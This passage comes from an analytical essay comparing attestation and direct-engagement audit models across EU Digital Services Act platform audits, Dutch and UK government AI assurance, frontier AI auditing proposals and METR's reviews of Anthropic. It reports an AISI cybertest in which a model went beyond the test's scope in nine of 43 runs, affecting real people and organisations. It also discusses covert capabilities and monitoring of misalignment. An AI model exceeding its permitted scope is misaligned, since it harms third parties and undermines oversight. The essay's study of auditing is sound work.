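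The missing chatbot illustrates the completeness problem in company-led assessments. An auditor is supposed to catch such omissions, because the regulation requires auditors to check whether the platform identified its risks appropriately. BDO gave no opinion on some subjects in its 2025 audit, including the risk assessment, so the audit did not provide this safeguard.

The consultancy FTI Consulting had audited X a year earlier and worked differently. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, FTI gives its own finding on each obligation and doesn't present these findings as a check on a management assertion. FTI cites standards from ISACA, an association for information systems auditors, rather than ISAE 3000. The audit is best read as a direct engagement, though FTI doesn't use the term and the classification is less certain than for YouTube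 or Zalando.

Some of FTI's findings came from its own tests. For example, X had said its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI found that it worked worldwide. But FTI depended on X for much of its evidence, and notes that X's concerns about commercially sensitive and legally privileged information limited what it could collect. FTI also describes reasonable assurance as comfort "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved", which sounds weaker than the "high but not absolute" level in the regulation.

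FTI reached conclusions on subjects that BDO later left open, and the Commission disagreed with some of them. FTI found that X's advertising archive complied, although it thought the search function might be impractical. Zornetta notes that FTI also found X compliant on researchers' access to data, contrary to the Commission's preliminary finding. FTI was tougher on deceptive design, finding that X had no established process for identifying manipulative features.

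These disagreements are embarrassing for FTI, but they are weak evidence about direct engagements in general. BDO gave no opinion on the same points, so there is no attestation result to compare. The two audits also covered different periods and followed different professional standards.

### Later rounds of platform audits

Attestation is probably more common than direct engagements well beyond these examples. Zornetta reviewed the first 19 audits and found that all but those of X and Wikipedia used ISAE 3000, which suits attestation better. She also found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents, with limited evidence of independent testing.

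The second round covered 23 platforms. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) count 19 negative opinions among the 21 reports published by early December 2025. All three work for KPMG, which audits platforms under the act. The count makes the results look worse than they are, because one failure is enough for a negative opinion. Across individual obligations, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. It is unclear from these figures whether platforms improved or whether benchmarks and auditors became less strict.

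In the third round, for 2025–2026, auditors must also check whether platforms that signed the EU's disinformation code keep their commitments. Gjorgjiev and colleagues expect the Commission's new guidelines on protecting minors to influence the audits too, and say that platforms could adopt them as benchmarks. Platforms would then have less control over the criteria, and auditors could keep using attestation.

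### Malta and the Netherlands

Malta's Digital Innovation Authority runs a voluntary certification scheme in which auditors review a system's code against the applicant's claims about it. This is close to attestation, although the auditor examines the technology directly.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, took the direct approach in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It used a framework it had developed itself, with questions about governance, data and models, privacy, and computer security, to audit nine algorithms that public bodies were using. Only three met all the basic requirements. The problems with the other six included risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

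The court did not need the public bodies to claim that their algorithms were sound, which some would have found hard to do honestly. It wrote its own criteria, but it published them, so outsiders can see what it was looking for.

The six failures out of nine in the court's audit, compared with the mostly positive conclusions on individual obligations in the platform audits, don't show that direct engagements are tougher. The court is a public body with a legal mandate, while platforms choose and pay their auditors and supply the benchmarks. Any of these differences could make an audit tougher, regardless of who does the measuring.

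## Which model do UK policy and frontier AI proposals adopt?

The UK government's three main documents on AI assurance borrow from accounting but don't specify whether to use attestation or direct engagements. Proposals for auditing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the companies that build them, tend to recommend both.

### The UK's 2021 roadmap

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, based its account of assurance on the accounting model. In CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), an engagement needs a three-party relationship between the responsible party, the practitioner and the user, as well as an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, enough good evidence and a conclusion. ISAE 3000 also has a measurer, whose identity determines whether the engagement is attestation or direct. The roadmap leaves this role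 out, so a reader who learned about assurance from it would have no reason to ask who the measurer is.

CDEI's language leans towards attestation. The conclusion covers the "subject matter information", and engagements are a way of making and assessing claims to which organisations can be held. In the roadmap's shorter edition, CDEI hopes for an industry that verifies whether AI systems "do what they claim, in the way they claim". (AI systems don't publish claims about themselves, so CDEI presumably means their developers' claims.)

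The roadmap includes techniques suited to both direct and attestation engagements, though a technique alone does not determine the type of engagement. Performance tests, bias audits and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, measure the system. For impact assessments, CDEI suggests giving assurance on the assessment process and on the company's steps to reduce harm. Canada's government, for example, requires its departments to answer 48 questions about the risks of an automated decision system and 33 about mitigation. An auditor who checked a department's answers would be doing attestation work.

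CDEI came closest to the distinction between attestation and direct engagements when it observed that some established fields rely on direct performance testing, while others review processes or check that accountable people have thought about the right issues. This separates kinds of evidence but doesn't specify who does the measuring. In a blog post earlier that year, CDEI (2021) had also distinguished "compliance assurance", which compares a system with existing standards, from "risk assurance", in which the assessor asks an open-ended question about how the system works. Compliance assurance could follow either model, but risk assurance is hard to fit into ISAE 3000 until someone turns the open-ended question into criteria.

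### The 2024 guide and the 2025 roadmap

The UK science department's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy but uses it more loosely to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. A company that tests its own model and publishes the score has carried out assurance by this definition, but under ISAE 3000 it has only produced subject matter information, and assurance begins when an independent auditor checks that information.

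One of the guide's examples starts out much like a direct engagement. A company has built an AI system to sift job applicants. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the staff, obtains data and access, and measures the outcomes. The auditor finds that the model favours applicants from a certain area, which could be a proxy for ethnicity, age or disability, and then helps the developers make fixes. If the same auditor measured the tool again a year later, it would be assessing its own fixes, which is a clear self-review threat. New York City's independence rules might also disqualify the auditor because it helped develop the tool.

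In another example, a bank hires a consultancy to verify mathematically that an updated mortgage model meets its requirements. This also resembles a direct engagement. In a third, a manufacturer pays an outside firm to review its compliance with foreign rules. This is closer to consulting, because the review helps the manufacturer understand its own position but gives no conclusion for anyone else. Like the accountants, though, the government insists on benchmarks: "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

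By 2025 the UK government had become more concerned with the quality of auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers three options, which are certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The government preferred certifying professionals in the near term, following the example of cybersecurity, which already has a professional council, rather than accounting. A consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information auditors need from their clients.

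That last task affects the choice of audit model more than the government acknowledges. Some assurance services need "white box" access to a system's inner workings, while others need only documents. Auditors told the government that they often can't get the information they need, partly because clients worry about confidentiality. A client that provides documents but no access to the AI system largely prevents auditors from measuring the system directly, however the contract describes the engagement.

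Process certification could have especially helped direct engagements, because certifying an auditor's method for testing models would supply some of the outside checking that these engagements lack. But the government decided that the market wasn't ready. Best practice is still changing, and certification is slow. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, it takes six months to a year on average.

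The UK has in effect left the choice of model to whoever commissions each audit. In a 2025 paper, CPA Canada and the AICPA similarly treat the choice as one to make for each engagement.

### The AI Security Institute

The UK government also tests AI models itself, through the AI Security Institute (AISI). In one test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings in August 2026, and Anthropic published its own analysis in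 October.

AISI did the measuring, as the auditor does in a direct engagement. But its count of nine runs out of 43 is not an assurance conclusion, because AISI was reporting an incident and gave no opinion on whether the model met a standard. The result is also a poor guide to products that have the safeguards switched on.

The test does illustrate an advantage of measuring directly. AISI set out to measure hacking ability, but its most important finding was about something else. An auditor assigned to check a developer's reported hacking score might have had no reason to look at what else the model did.

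### Is ISAE 3000 enough?

The AI field has put a lot of effort into defining independence and credible reporting. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that much of this effort is unnecessary because ISAE 3000 already covers both. Brown has a commercial interest in the argument, since his firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for the European Commission to base the Digital Services Act audits on ISAE 3000.

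Brown points out that the measurer can be a specialist technical firm. The developer would be the responsible party, and a regulator or business customer could hire the auditor and use the report. This would still be an attestation engagement, but the developer would not be assessing its own work. It would also ease the shortage Brown describes of firms that are both skilled at testing AI and trained in assurance. However, ISAE 3000 requires independence of the auditor but not of the measurer, so a specialist firm that depended on the developer for its income could be almost as biased as the developer.

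Brown thinks the field lacks suitable criteria. An auditor can check whether selection rates fall within a set tolerance under a named standard, but cannot audit the claim that "the system is fair". Brown says the large accounting firms coped with the procedural parts of the Digital Services Act, such as checking whether a platform had a process for managing risk. Criteria for how the algorithms behaved were largely absent, so firms had to develop their own.

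Brown also asks how standards written for balance sheets apply to systems whose output varies from run to run. AISI's test shows why this is difficult. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate stretches from about 11% to 35%. Suppose the developer had reported a rate of 15%. An auditor with these 43 runs could not call that a misstatement, and could not confirm it either. To estimate a rate near 21% to within five percentage points, the auditor would need about 250 runs:

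$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.21 \times 0.79}{0.05^2} \approx 255$$

The problem arises under both models. In a direct engagement, the auditor would have to publish the 21% with a wide margin of error or pay for more runs.

Brown's point about criteria is more convincing than his point about structure. ISAE 3000 suits attestation better than direct engagements, so it is less useful than Brown implies to an auditor who wants to measure an AI system directly. He treats the choice between the two as a detail of implementation, but he says the field needs an independent check that a system behaves "the way someone claims it does", which is attestation.

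### The frontier AI auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two models. It defines auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Verifying claims is close to attestation, while the evaluation is closer to a direct engagement because the auditor can be the first to apply the standards. Auditors would do both for four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

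The audit would cover the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. A test of one model can miss risks that come from how a company makes decisions or secures its computers.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
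- **AAL-2** is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less for granted. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. It isn't feasible yet either.

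Auditors would get more access as the level and scope of the audit increased. This could include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors might work on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI tool might summarise documents that the auditors couldn't see.

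These levels don't correspond to the two types of engagement, so a reader who sees "AAL-2" on a report would still need to find out who measured what. An auditor could reach AAL-4 by only checking the developer's claims, provided the checks were thorough enough to expose a lie. The levels also differ from limited and reasonable assurance, because a higher level brings a wider scope as well as more confidence.

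Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics instead of validating an approach that the company picked in advance, and they want to protect the criteria against gaming. This would avoid a problem with the Digital Services Act, under which platforms supply their own benchmarks. But it would also concentrate power in auditors, which worries critics of direct engagements. The proposed checks on that power include accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB.

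Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from more demand for audits. According to the paper, not every listed author endorses every claim.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has done work that resembles both models, although these classifications are a matter of interpretation. Its October 2026 review of a self-assessment by Anthropic is the closest to attestation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, which broadly means AI pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. The eight claims serve as an assertion. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Anthropic's own AI,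 Claude, which offers little independence.

For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

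An auditor who gave an opinion only on whether the risk was low could have approved Anthropic's statement. The disagreement about why the risk was low is more useful to readers, because limited capabilities offer no protection once models become more capable.

The review falls well short of a full attestation engagement, in which an auditor would normally look for evidence beyond the client's own account. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback.

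METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was another check on the company's claims. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That finding is hard to translate into assurance terms. If a developer asserted that no model had crossed a threshold, an auditor who found a crossing merely plausible could neither declare the assertion wrong nor give a clean opinion.

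The other document from the same project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is closer to a direct engagement because METR itself assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, outsiders can't repeat the assessment, which removes one of the usual ways to catch an auditor's mistakes in a direct engagement. This is a serious loss here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

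An outside evaluation can also depend mostly on the company's own measurements. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. Its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, and background information from METR's earlier work. METR added a small number of its own tests over ten business days. It formed its own judgement, as in a direct engagement, but Anthropic had already done much of the measuring. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved it. METR was not paid for the work, which at least removed the usual pressure from a fee.

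### Proposals for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would combine company risk assessments with outside testing and auditing. The legislation would also place evaluators inside AI companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and let the government block risky training. Amodei had already called in September for embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

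Combining a company risk assessment with outside testing resembles the section 404 arrangement for financial controls. It would amount to attestation if the testers had to give a conclusion on the company's assessment. If they only published their own results, the law would produce two separate measurements, which readers would have to reconcile. Embedded evaluators could serve either model, since they are distinguished by their access.

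David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Karpf (2026) had raised a related concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay. Karpf asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

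Others objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft did not require evaluators to have a licence. This gap would matter more in a direct engagement than in an attestation, because readers depend on the evaluator for the measurement as well as the conclusion. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

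Virginia is moving more slowly. According to Brown, a state law enacted in April 2026 directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI models or applications, is feasible. The commission had until November 1, 2026 to report, and had to consider the available risk metrics, standards for reducing risk, methods for judging whether risk-reduction measures work, and other states' practices. The mandate favours neither attestation nor direct engagements, because "verification" suggests checking a developer's claims, but an organisation that "assesses" a model could equally do the measuring itself.
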